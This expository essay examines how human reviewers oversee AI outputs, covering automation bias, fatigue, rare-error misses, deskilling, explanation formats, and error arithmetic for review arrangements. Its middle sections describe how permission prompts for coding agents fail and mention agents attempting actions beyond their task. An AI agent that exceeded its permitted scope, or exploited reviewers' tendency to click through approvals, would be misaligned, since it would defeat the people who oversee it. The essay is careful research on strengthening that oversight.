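The fall in the rejection rate from 30% to 12% looks like automation bias, but it could also be learning. If 88 of every 100 reported clots are real, radiologists who rejected 30 were wrong about at least 18, and those who later rejected 12 may have been exactly right. If only 70 are real, radiologists in the first year may have been exactly right, and the later ones accepted at least 18 false alarms, each of which could put a patient on blood thinners unnecessarily. Because the rejection rates are the same in both cases, someone would have to reread a sample of the reported clots from each year, without knowing what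 the software or the radiologist had concluded, to tell them apart.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found some hints about who was right in these disagreements by looking at patients who had another scan within 30 days. When radiologists had rejected a clot that the software reported, the same disagreement never recurred on the second scan. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the software had not found, both found no clot on 54% of the later scans. The software could have been right the first time, or treatment could have dissolved the clot. Only 3.8% of patients had a second scan that soon, and they were presumably not typical. Death rates stayed about the same after the software was introduced, but radiologists and the software disagreed on only about 3% of scans, so a change in how radiologists settled those disagreements would be unlikely to show up in mortality.

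The paper also suggests that radiologists may have agreed with the software partly because they feared liability. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses an alert leaves a record of the mistake, while one who accepts a false alarm can say the software raised it. This motive would have little to do with learning or inattention.

Individual radiologists varied widely. The group that disagreed most rejected about 65% of the reported clots at the start, about 30% in the second year and about 50% by the fifth, so some may have deferred too much temporarily. The median radiologist ended up rejecting none, but a typical radiologist read about five of these scans a month and would have seen only six or seven alerts a year, which makes that result less worrying than it sounds.

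How often radiologists disagreed with the software is also a poor indicator of how carefully they looked. Those who examined its preview image for 26% of alerts agreed with the software 91% of the time, while those who examined it for 8% or 45% of alerts agreed 81% of the time. Some radiologists seem to have rejected alerts after studying them, and others without looking.

### Too little trust

Reviewers also reject good advice. According to Medical Economics, about 75% of studies on the subject find that people distrust and override algorithms even after hearing that the algorithm is more accurate, and the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

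*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with professional radiologists. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, although extra information about the patient did. The paper describes two mistakes behind this: the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves.

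The second mistake is to treat the model's agreement as new evidence when it relied on the same source as the reviewer. Suppose the doctor's letter in the care-allowance file makes the caseworker think a refusal is three times as likely to be right as wrong, or 75%. The model also proposes a refusal, which it generally does four times as often when a refusal is right as when it is wrong. If the model has evidence of its own, she should multiply her odds of 3 to 1 by four, which gives 12 to 1, or 92%. If the model relied on the same letter, its agreement adds nothing, and she should stay at 75%. A caseworker who always multiplies will be far too sure when she and the model have read the same misleading page.

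The same reviewer can trust a model too little when it disagrees with her and too much when it agrees. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a similar pattern in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants responded too little to the AI's predictions, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement, but also made less effort when the AI was confident.

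Reviewers often accept wrong advice and often override correct advice, so a remedy has to do more than change how often they reject it. Reviewers who become more suspicious in general catch more wrong advice but also override more correct advice.

### Reminders and confidence cues

The simplest remedy is a notice on the screen that the model makes mistakes, perhaps with its error rate. The caseworker then knows that about 20 of her 200 drafts are wrong but not which ones, so she has no reason to open one file rather than another. The notice may help reviewers who badly misjudge the model's reliability, as several of Alberdi's readers did. But if people often keep distrusting an algorithm after hearing that it is more accurate than they are, a general warning may not reduce their trust much either.

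A confidence cue is more useful in principle because it varies from case to case. The office could colour a draft green when the model's confidence is high and amber when it is low, and the caseworker could spend her time on the amber ones. In Song's study, readers made better use of the model's suggestions when its confidence was high (odds ratio 3.82), though the effect was weaker among experts. This association doesn't show that displaying confidence helped, since suggestions may also be easier to use when the model's confidence is high and the suggestions are correct.

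The colours help the caseworker only if enough of the wrong drafts are marked amber. Suppose she catches 12 of the 20 wrong drafts without any colours. With the colours, she checks amber drafts closely and catches 85% of the wrong ones, but she skims the green drafts and catches only 30%. If 14 of the 20 wrong drafts are amber, she catches about 14 in total. If only 5 are amber, she catches about 9, which is fewer than she caught without the colours.

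The model in the running example would probably colour its refusal green, because the doctor's letter gives a clear date, the arithmetic is simple, and the model has not used the nurse's note. Its confidence reflects the evidence it used, so the colour is least reliable when a draft is wrong because it left something out. Before switching on the colours, the office should compare them with the correct outcomes in a few hundred closed cases and count how many of the wrong drafts are green.

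### Formats of explanation

Explanations are supposed to let a reviewer see where the model went wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three explanation formats in a randomised experiment with 101 US radiologists, each of whom diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and images. One group had no advice. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

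| Format | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases where the explanation itself was right and cases where it was wrong.)

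Step-by-step reasoning produced the only gain that was clearly larger than chance. Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to physicians judging better whether the model was right. Their data support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the ranked list, but not with a bare diagnosis. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25–31% of the time with hardly any explanation. The reasoning seems to have made them more willing to accept right answers, but no better at rejecting wrong ones.

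The model was right more often when it reasoned step by step, which helped the radiologists who saw that format regardless of how well they reviewed the output. Step-by-step reasoning still did better after a statistical adjustment for this. But on the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, it had no significant advantage. The radiologists' accuracy on those cases was 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the bare diagnosis. The figures for wrong advice rest on very few cases, since the step-by-step version gave the wrong diagnosis in only four of the 20. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistake unaided, but the study counts them as having followed the model.

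The ranked list did badly, which is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one idea too early. According to the paper, five named options look complete, so the physician chooses among them instead of looking for a sixth. Similarly, if an office has its model draft two competing letters and each is just an option with a sentence of support, the caseworker may pick the better-sounding one and never ask what both left out.

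The radiologists found the formats about equally helpful, so asking staff which explanation they prefer would not have identified the best one. Song's results support the same conclusion. A more persuasive explanation increases acceptance of both right and wrong answers, so an office that chooses the most convincing explanations may raise its error rate. A page reference is more useful to the caseworker than a convincing argument because she can check it against the file.

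### Training

All 44 of Qazi's physicians had received 20 hours of training in critically evaluating AI output, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. The training may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from older research that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

The attention account may explain why a course would have limited effect. A caseworker who has taken the course may know that models make mistakes but still have forty drafts to clear by five o'clock. Checking takes her as long as before and still seldom turns up an error.

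Training might do more if it concerned specific errors. Megalokonomou argues that training has to show people how and when their own judgement is likely to fail, and that telling them AI can be wrong isn't enough. Her group is developing such a programme for teachers. In the care-allowance office, new staff could review twenty closed files with the model's drafts, some of which overlook a report, and then see which errors they had approved. They would learn that the model tends to take its dates from the doctor, so they would know to check those dates. The training would need updating whenever the office changed its model, because the new one might make different mistakes.

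### Reasons before approval

The Home Office tool described earlier prompts officials to explain a rejection but not an acceptance. Asking for reasons only when they accept, or in both cases, would remove the incentive to accept. Writing out the reasons might also make reviewers think about the decision.

With a language model, however, the reasons are already on the screen. A caseworker who has to justify the refusal can copy "help began in May, less than six months before the application" from the draft, and the record will look as though she has examined the case. Qazi's trial suggests this is a real problem. Its scoring covered the evidence for and against each diagnosis, so the physicians had to give reasons as well as an answer, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial did not compare them with physicians who gave only a diagnosis, so writing reasons may have helped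 a little.

It would be better to ask the reviewer for the earliest date on which anyone in the file reports daily help, with the page number, than to ask why she agrees. To answer properly, she has to search the reports rather than rely on the draft, and the search leads to page 31 whatever the model's output. The software can then compare her date with the draft's and hold the letter if they differ. Because she gets the same question for every applicant, it doesn't encourage her to reject drafts that are right.

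None of these experiments tested such a question. Answering it takes several minutes per file, which is much of the time the draft was meant to save. It also covers only the facts someone thought to ask about, so it would not help an applicant whose bank statements belong to another man. The office could base the question on its own past mistakes and ask it only before refusals, where an error does the most harm.

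## Fatigue, rare errors and loss of skill in reviewers

A question that sends the caseworker back to every file helps only if she still searches properly late in the day. Her attention may fall during a session. Even when she is fresh, she may miss errors because they are rare. After months of relying on a model, she may also lose some of the skill she needs to recognise them. These problems need different remedies. A break should help a tired reviewer, but it won't make errors less rare or restore a skill she has stopped using.

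### One dangerous command among routine requests

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command on a user's computer, so users have to review many small requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid professional testers working in a practice environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

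Anthropic was comparing these reviewers with its own product, an automated check that replaces most of the requests, so it stood to benefit if they scored low. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, so developers guarding real work may do better.

The drop from 17% to 5% may have causes other than fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had already answered 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start. They had also seen 50 harmless requests in a row, which gave them reason to expect another. Even if fatigue explains the whole drop, it isn't the main problem, because about 83% of testers who saw the command early in the session approved it.

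Some of the decline may carry over from one day to the next. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents over seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

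Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because a reviewer with good reason to trust the code would approve more of it but inspect it just as closely. That inference is shaky, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on and the study didn't measure whether the code improved. The same gap made it hard to tell why the radiologists came to reject fewer of the clots their software reported.

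### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of single commands but reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes. A plan appears once and may cover an hour of work, so it seems worth reading. An office might conclude that it should ask people for fewer, larger approvals.

But these rates measure how often people reject plans and commands, not how often they catch bad ones. Most commands are probably harmless, so approving 97% of them could be close to correct, and a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different approach. Comparing how carefully people review plans and commands would require knowing how many of each were bad.

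Plans are also easier to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval requests show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Even someone who reads that request carefully learns very little from it. If this explains the difference, making requests clearer would help more than reducing their number.

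One experiment suggests that cutting the number of requests isn't enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do without asking. They saw fewer requests for actions that went beyond the task than people using the other designs, but approved a larger share of them. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead under their rules, they had personally approved 133. The rules determined which requests each person saw, so the comparison is confounded, although this group's approval rate was also the highest when each of the same seven actions was compared separately. A better test would put the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a single request for others, and compare how often each group refused it.

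### Missing what seldom appears

Psychologists study rare errors with search tasks, such as finding a letter T among many Ls or a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that Wolfe and colleagues found people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

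*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people wanted much more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. It found no reliable change in how well they could tell targets from everything else.

To see how much this can matter, suppose that each draft leaves the caseworker with some level of suspicion. It averages 0 for right drafts and *d* for wrong ones, and in both groups it varies around the average with a standard deviation of 1. She rejects a draft when her suspicion passes a threshold. If a share *e* of drafts are wrong, the threshold that gives the fewest mistakes in total is

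*d*/2 + ln((1 − *e*)/*e*)/*d*.

With *d* = 2, a reviewer who uses this threshold gets the following results:

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Catch rate | False-override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

Her eyesight, knowledge and effort are the same in every row. When 1% of drafts are wrong, she lets nine in ten of the wrong ones through because, on these assumptions, rejecting more drafts would produce more mistakes overall. This makes sense only if all mistakes are equally bad. If the office considers missing a wrong draft ten times as bad as overriding a right one, the best threshold falls and she should catch 44% of wrong drafts. An office that rates its reviewers on overall accuracy therefore pushes them towards missing rare errors.

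Later work has qualified the laboratory result. Caruso's analysis found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Such feedback is rare in workplaces, so these experiments may exaggerate what happens there. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, which suggests that journals may have favoured striking results. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* found that neither experts nor novices adjusted their threshold without feedback. *Hip fracture or not?* found that non-experts reported more fractures when fractures were rare, the reverse of the usual effect.

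Boredom may be part of the explanation too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses. These participants got no feedback, so their threshold may have shifted less than in other experiments, which would make attention account for a larger share of the misses. If Dewis and colleagues are right, rare errors and falling attention are partly the same problem, because long runs of correct drafts bore reviewers.

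The obvious remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including pairing searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they increased false alarms as well. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success spreading known targets through the task. Students found more of the real targets without more false alarms, but mainly when the known targets resembled the real ones. By analogy, planting drafts with wrong dates might help the caseworker find other wrong dates, but not a missing request for back payment. (Seeded errors can also serve to audit reviewers.)

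All these people were searching images for a target they could picture. A wrong refusal has no typical appearance, and the evidence against it may be on a page the reviewer never opens. These differences probably make rare errors harder to find in casework, but the search experiments can't show how much harder.

### Colonoscopy without the software

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from four Polish clinics that introduced software for spotting growths during colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the software. The study by Budzyń and colleagues, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), compared only examinations done without it, 795 in the three months before the introduction and 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found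 at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Critics offer other explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Osmani also doubts that people with more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou adds that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument. If they withdrew it faster, they could have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill.

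van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose "skill reallocation" instead, in which doctors practise detection less and put more attention into other parts of the examination. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did stay almost the same (0.062 and 0.063), which is some comfort. But a patient examined without the software still needs a doctor who can find growths unaided. In a published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their own work hypothesis-generating.

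*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI software. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and 27.2% after it was taken away. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but almost all of that gain disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination.

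The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Perhaps doctors search less thoroughly while they have the software, and recover after they stop using it. An office that runs its model every day is more like the Polish case, and would see the problem when the model was down or wrong.

The evidence remains thin. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the Polish result as a signal from a single before-and-after study. AI may also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who had learned with such software later performed better colonoscopies, though they studied only six endoscopists.

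Colonoscopy software marks a spot on a screen, and the doctor still does the examination. A caseworker who only approves drafts gives up more of the work, because she no longer finds the evidence, applies the six-month rule or writes the reasons. If skill does fade with disuse, she could lose more of it than the doctors did. A colleague who joins after the model is introduced may never learn these tasks, and the office will have none of her work from before the model to compare with her later performance.

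### Two hundred drafts in five hours

Suppose the care-allowance office gives one caseworker 200 drafts a day and she spends 90 seconds on each. That takes five hours without a pause. If 1% of the drafts are wrong, she sees two wrong drafts a day. If she catches 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, she stops 0.27 a day on average and about 1.7 go out. The office pays for more than 18 hours of review for every error she catches.

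The 13.6% comes from a different task, but the result doesn't depend on it much. If the reviewer caught 17% of errors, as the testers did early on, 1.66 would pass each day, compared with 1.9 at their later rate of 5%. Keeping her fresh all day would prevent about one wrong decision every four days. If she caught a third of the errors, like the average physician in Biro's study, 1.3 would still pass each day.

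A reviewer who has five hours to check 200 letters has 90 seconds for each. That is enough time to read the letter, but not the forty-page file behind it. If reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, she can read 15 in five hours. The other 185 won't get a real review, however alert, well trained and conscientious she is.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna spent far less time on each case. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that they had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of the previous year, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, the caseworker would finish her 200 drafts in four minutes. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. The system, PXDX, was a matching program, not a language model. It compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments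 that Cigna accepted for it, and sent the mismatches to a doctor to deny.

One Cigna medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months, according to an internal spreadsheet. Even at 90 seconds each, reviewing them would have taken about 3,000 hours, which is roughly nine people working full time over those two months. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared. Fatigue, rare errors and fading skill hardly matter in such a system, because even a rested expert can't examine a claim in 1.2 seconds.

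Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and it disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that the company used the system to reject claims quickly, and its designer, Alan Muney, said no doctor or nurse reviewed those cases.

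A doctor named Nick van Terheyden appealed against the denial of a $350 blood test and lost. He won seven months after the test, when an outside reviewer found it medically necessary. Few patients get that far, and Cigna estimated that only 5% would appeal, so its doctors would seldom have learned that a denial was wrong.

Maryland's insurance regulator said the system as described raised "some red flags". The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members then sued in California, accusing the company of failing to review claims thoroughly and fairly. Cigna answered that it uses technology to verify coding. A later ProPublica investigation, excerpted by the doctors' group PNHP, found time targets in other parts of the company, such as four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Medical directors had complained that they couldn't do a good job in that time.

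### Changing the workload

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists ways to protect reviewers, including enforced breaks, rotation, shifts, reviewing related actions together, and regular work without AI. These draw on research about attention and automation, but they are mostly proposals. An office that adopts one should treat it as a trial and measure the share of errors reviewers catch before and after.

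None of these studies tested a daily cap, so the case for one rests on arithmetic. The cap has to give the reviewer more time per case. If the office stops her after 50 drafts but still allows 90 seconds for each, on the testers' figures it can at best keep her catch rate near 17%. If it caps her at 15 files and gives her the same five hours, she can read all of them.

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that no one person handles too much of the AI's work, and checking long runs of approvals a second time. Rotation might keep reviewers from settling into a habit, but it also moves them on just as they learn which errors the model tends to make. Their study did not test either measure.

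Mitchell and colleagues would also rotate people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and van de Sande and colleagues suggest scheduled practice with the AI switched off. In the Polish study, however, doctors did almost half of their examinations (648 of 1,382) without the software after it arrived, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If that was a real loss of skill, alternating did not prevent it. Unaided work would still show the office whether its staff can manage without the model.

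The caseworker could batch related steps, approving one applicant's decision, letter and payment date together, which would give her a chance to notice if the dates disagree. She could also batch unrelated cases, approving fifty refusals with one signature as Cigna's doctors did, but this saves time only because she doesn't look at them. The high rejection rate for plans is weak evidence for grouping related steps and no evidence for signing off unrelated cases together.

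Sampling gives the reviewer fewer cases, so she has enough time for each. Suppose she catches 80% of the errors in a file when she has 20 minutes to read it. If she reads 15 of the 200 files at random, she will see 7.5% of the wrong drafts and stop about 0.12 a day, less than half as many as she stopped by skimming all 200. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to stop individual errors, though it is good for estimating how often the model is wrong. To stop more errors than skimming does, her 15 files would have to contain at least 17% of the wrong drafts, which requires the office to choose files whose drafts are more than twice as likely as average to be wrong.

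*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's similar argument for sending people only the actions that are uncertain or have a large impact. It matters who judges the uncertainty, because the model would probably be confident about refusing the man whose daughter dresses him. If the office instead selected refusals where the file contains reports from more than one professional, his case would qualify, and the caseworker would have 20 minutes to reach page 31.

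## Comparing the arrangements by the errors they let through

An office can estimate how many wrong decisions each arrangement will let through once it has measured how often its caseworker and its model are wrong, and how the caseworker responds when the two disagree.

### One thousand decisions

This example uses invented figures for 1,000 yes-or-no decisions on the care allowance. The caseworker alone gets 15% of them wrong (*h* = 0.15), and the model alone gets 10% wrong (*m* = 0.10). Both are wrong on 4% of files (*b* = 0.04), where they agree because there are only two possible answers. That leaves 110 files that only the caseworker gets wrong and 60 that only the model gets wrong.

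Under draft-then-approve, the share of wrong decisions is

*m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)*f*,

where *c* is her catch rate and *f* her false-override rate. With *c* = 0.40 and *f* = 0.02, she signs 60 of the 100 wrong drafts and spoils 18 of the 900 right ones, so 78 errors go out.

A first opinion follows the same formula, because she gives her only answer after seeing the model's, but her rates should differ because she reads the file herself. In Fogliato's study, the radiologists who saw the AI's marks from the start caught 62% of its errors and overrode 4% of its right answers. At those rates, 74 errors would get through.

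With the model as second reader, the share is

*h* − (*h* − *b*)*s* + (*m* − *b*)*r*.

When she and the model disagree, she switches to its answer a fraction *s* of the time if the model is right and a fraction *r* of the time if it is wrong. She starts with 150 errors. With *s* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.2, she corrects 66 of them and replaces 12 right answers with wrong ones, which leaves 96 errors.

For flagging-only, the share is

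*h*(1 − *ta*) + (1 − *h*)*uw*.

As before, *t* is the share of her errors that the model flags, and *u* is the share of her right decisions that it flags. She fixes a share *a* of the flagged errors and spoils a share *w* of the flagged right decisions. With *t* = 0.7 and *u* = 0.1, the model flags 105 of her errors and 85 of her right decisions, as it did for the new caseworker. With *a* = 0.6 and *w* = 0.05, she fixes 63 of those errors and spoils about four of those right decisions, which leaves 91 errors.

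Flagging beats second reading here only because of the assumption that she gives up a right answer after 5% of false flags but after 20% of mistaken second opinions. If both rates were 20%, flagging would leave 104 errors. In yes-or-no decisions the two arrangements are otherwise nearly the same, since flagging every disagreement amounts to giving a second opinion only when it differs from hers. The formula also treats *h* as fixed, but she may read less closely once she knows a check will follow.

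Two arrangements with the same number of errors can harm different people. Under drafting, 60 of the 78 errors are the model's own, and they are probably similar to each other. If the model uses the doctor's dates whenever two reports conflict, the same kind of applicant loses every time. Under second reading, only 12 of the 96 errors come from following the model. Another 44 are her own mistakes, which she kept after seeing the model's correct answer, and 40 are mistakes she and the model both made.

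### How the order reverses

Now suppose the model is wrong on 20% of files and shares 6% with the caseworker, while her own rates stay the same.

| Errors in 1,000 decisions | Model wrong on 10% | Model wrong on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker alone | 150 | 150 |
| Model alone | 100 | 200 |
| Draft-then-approve | 78 | 136 |
| Second reader | 96 | 124 |
| Flagging-only | 91 | 103 |

(A worse model also flags worse. The last figure assumes that it flags every disagreement, which means 90 of her 150 errors and 140 of her 850 right decisions.)

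Drafting starts from the model's errors and second reading starts from the human decision-maker's, so drafting suffers more when the model gets worse. If shared errors rise steadily between the better model and the worse one, the two arrangements let through equally many errors when the model is wrong on 16% of files. With the better model, drafting also lets through more errors than second reading if she catches fewer than 22% of the model's errors.

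An office could easily be on either side of these lines without knowing it. It may have a rough idea of *m* from complaints and appeals, but it won't know *b* or *c* unless someone sets out to measure them.

### When approval makes things worse

Approval improves on the model alone only under the condition given at the start, which in these symbols is

*mc* > (1 − *m*)*f*.

In the example, that means a catch rate above 18%. At 13.6%, the rate among Anthropic's paid testers, 104 errors go out, four more than if the office had sent every draft unread.

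The condition gets harder to meet as models improve. If *f* stays at 2%, a model that is wrong on 5% of files requires a catch rate of 38%, and one that is wrong on 2% requires 98%. If the model's error rate is slightly lower still, even a reviewer who catches every error can't meet the condition. In practice, *f* should fall when wrong drafts are rare. If it fell to 0.5%, a catch rate of about 25% would be enough for the 2% model.

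Wrong decisions fell from 150 to 104 per 1,000 after the office introduced the model. The whole gain comes from the model, and the reviewer has made things slightly worse. An office that only compares its new error rate with the old one would not see this, and the review step would look like a success.

### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), which researchers call "augmentation". But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so they did not achieve "synergy", an improvement over both people alone and AI alone. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two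 averages divided by the standard deviation.

The average combines gains and losses. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, which would explain this difference. Decision tasks showed losses, while tasks such as writing or drawing showed a gain that could be due to chance. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

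Those results predate most experiments with language models. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find, read and extract data from 420 papers on generative AI. The results were much the same. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). The estimated loss comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without outliers. The models tested in peer-reviewed experiments are also well behind current ones. Still, better models alone would not be expected to close this gap, because if the model improves and people keep overriding it at the same rate, the loss from adding them grows.

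Results were better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of the task. This finding is exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways. An office could still try dividing the work, for example by having the caseworker establish when daily help began and the model count the months and write the letter.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer a theory of when combining a person with an AI fails. The benefit of advice is the value of its new information minus the harm from using it badly. They study the harm from counting shared evidence twice, as Agarwal's radiologists did. When the person and the AI share little evidence, the combination does best until the AI is good enough to do better alone. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse, and only a stronger one improves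 them. With a large overlap, the combination is never best, and the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone. A caseworker and a model that both read no further than the doctor's letter have this large overlap.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It defines a rule for combining predictions as reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate party, and proves that every reliable rule is non-collaborative. Averaging, majority votes and deferring to the more confident party all fail this standard in some situations. The only exception is for a party that does nothing but correct the other's obvious errors, and high confidence doesn't make an error obvious. The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't rule out combinations that usually work.

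Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 written cases in which mixed groups of doctors and language models diagnosed more accurately than groups of either kind alone. When the models were wrong, a doctor often knew the answer. But the researchers simulated these groups by pooling more than 40,000 diagnoses, so no doctor had to decide whether to believe a model. The advantage was also larger for open-ended diagnoses than for yes-or-no questions, where mistakes coincide more often because there are fewer ways to be wrong.

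### Twelve readers and forty brain scans

A German study published in *Radiology* in May 2026 shows the difference between strong and weak readers in one experiment. According to AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much*, Severin Schramm and colleagues had 12 doctors read 40 difficult brain MRI scans. Four were neuroradiologists, four were radiology residents, and four were neurology or neurosurgery residents with no formal radiology training. Each doctor described the scan in writing and listed three possible diagnoses, then saw GPT-4.1's suggestions and could revise the list. An answer counted as right if the true diagnosis was among the three.

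The table shows these results alongside those of two experiments from the 2024 review, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both tasks.

| Who did what | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay participants, fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Lay participants, bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents, MRI | 43.2% | 63.2–67.1% | 62.6% |
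| Radiology residents, MRI | 59.6% | 71.8–77.6% | 74.4% |
| Neuroradiologists, MRI | 83.1% | 78.8–83.8% | 87.5% |

(The ranges for MRI cover three models, of which the doctors saw only GPT-4.1.)

The least experienced doctors gained the most, 19.4 percentage points, but still scored slightly below the models alone. The neuroradiologists gained only 4.4 points, which could be chance, but they were the only MRI group to score above the models' whole range. Saying that novices benefit most is therefore true but somewhat misleading, because the model raised them to about its own level.

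The doctors' results also depended on how they described the scans to the model. It received only these descriptions, not the scans, and the neuroradiologists wrote the most correct and complete ones. A resident who overlooks a lesion leaves it out of the description, so it is missing from the model's input too. This raises *b* in the formula. A benefits office would also raise *b* if it had trainees summarise files for a model meant to check their decisions.

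According to *LLM Support in Brain MRI Shows an Expertise Paradox*, doctors changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse, and some rejected correct suggestions. The study had four people in each group and used cases chosen for their difficulty, so its results don't show how large the gains would be on routine scans. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that novices are more easily misled by bad advice.

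### The case for letting the model decide

In the first version of the example, the caseworker's approval prevents 22 errors per 1,000 cases compared with the model alone. Reviewing 1,000 drafts takes her 25 hours, even at 90 seconds each. When the model is the second reader, she has to read every file, and only four fewer errors get through than with the model alone. An office might reasonably ask whether she should be deciding these cases at all.

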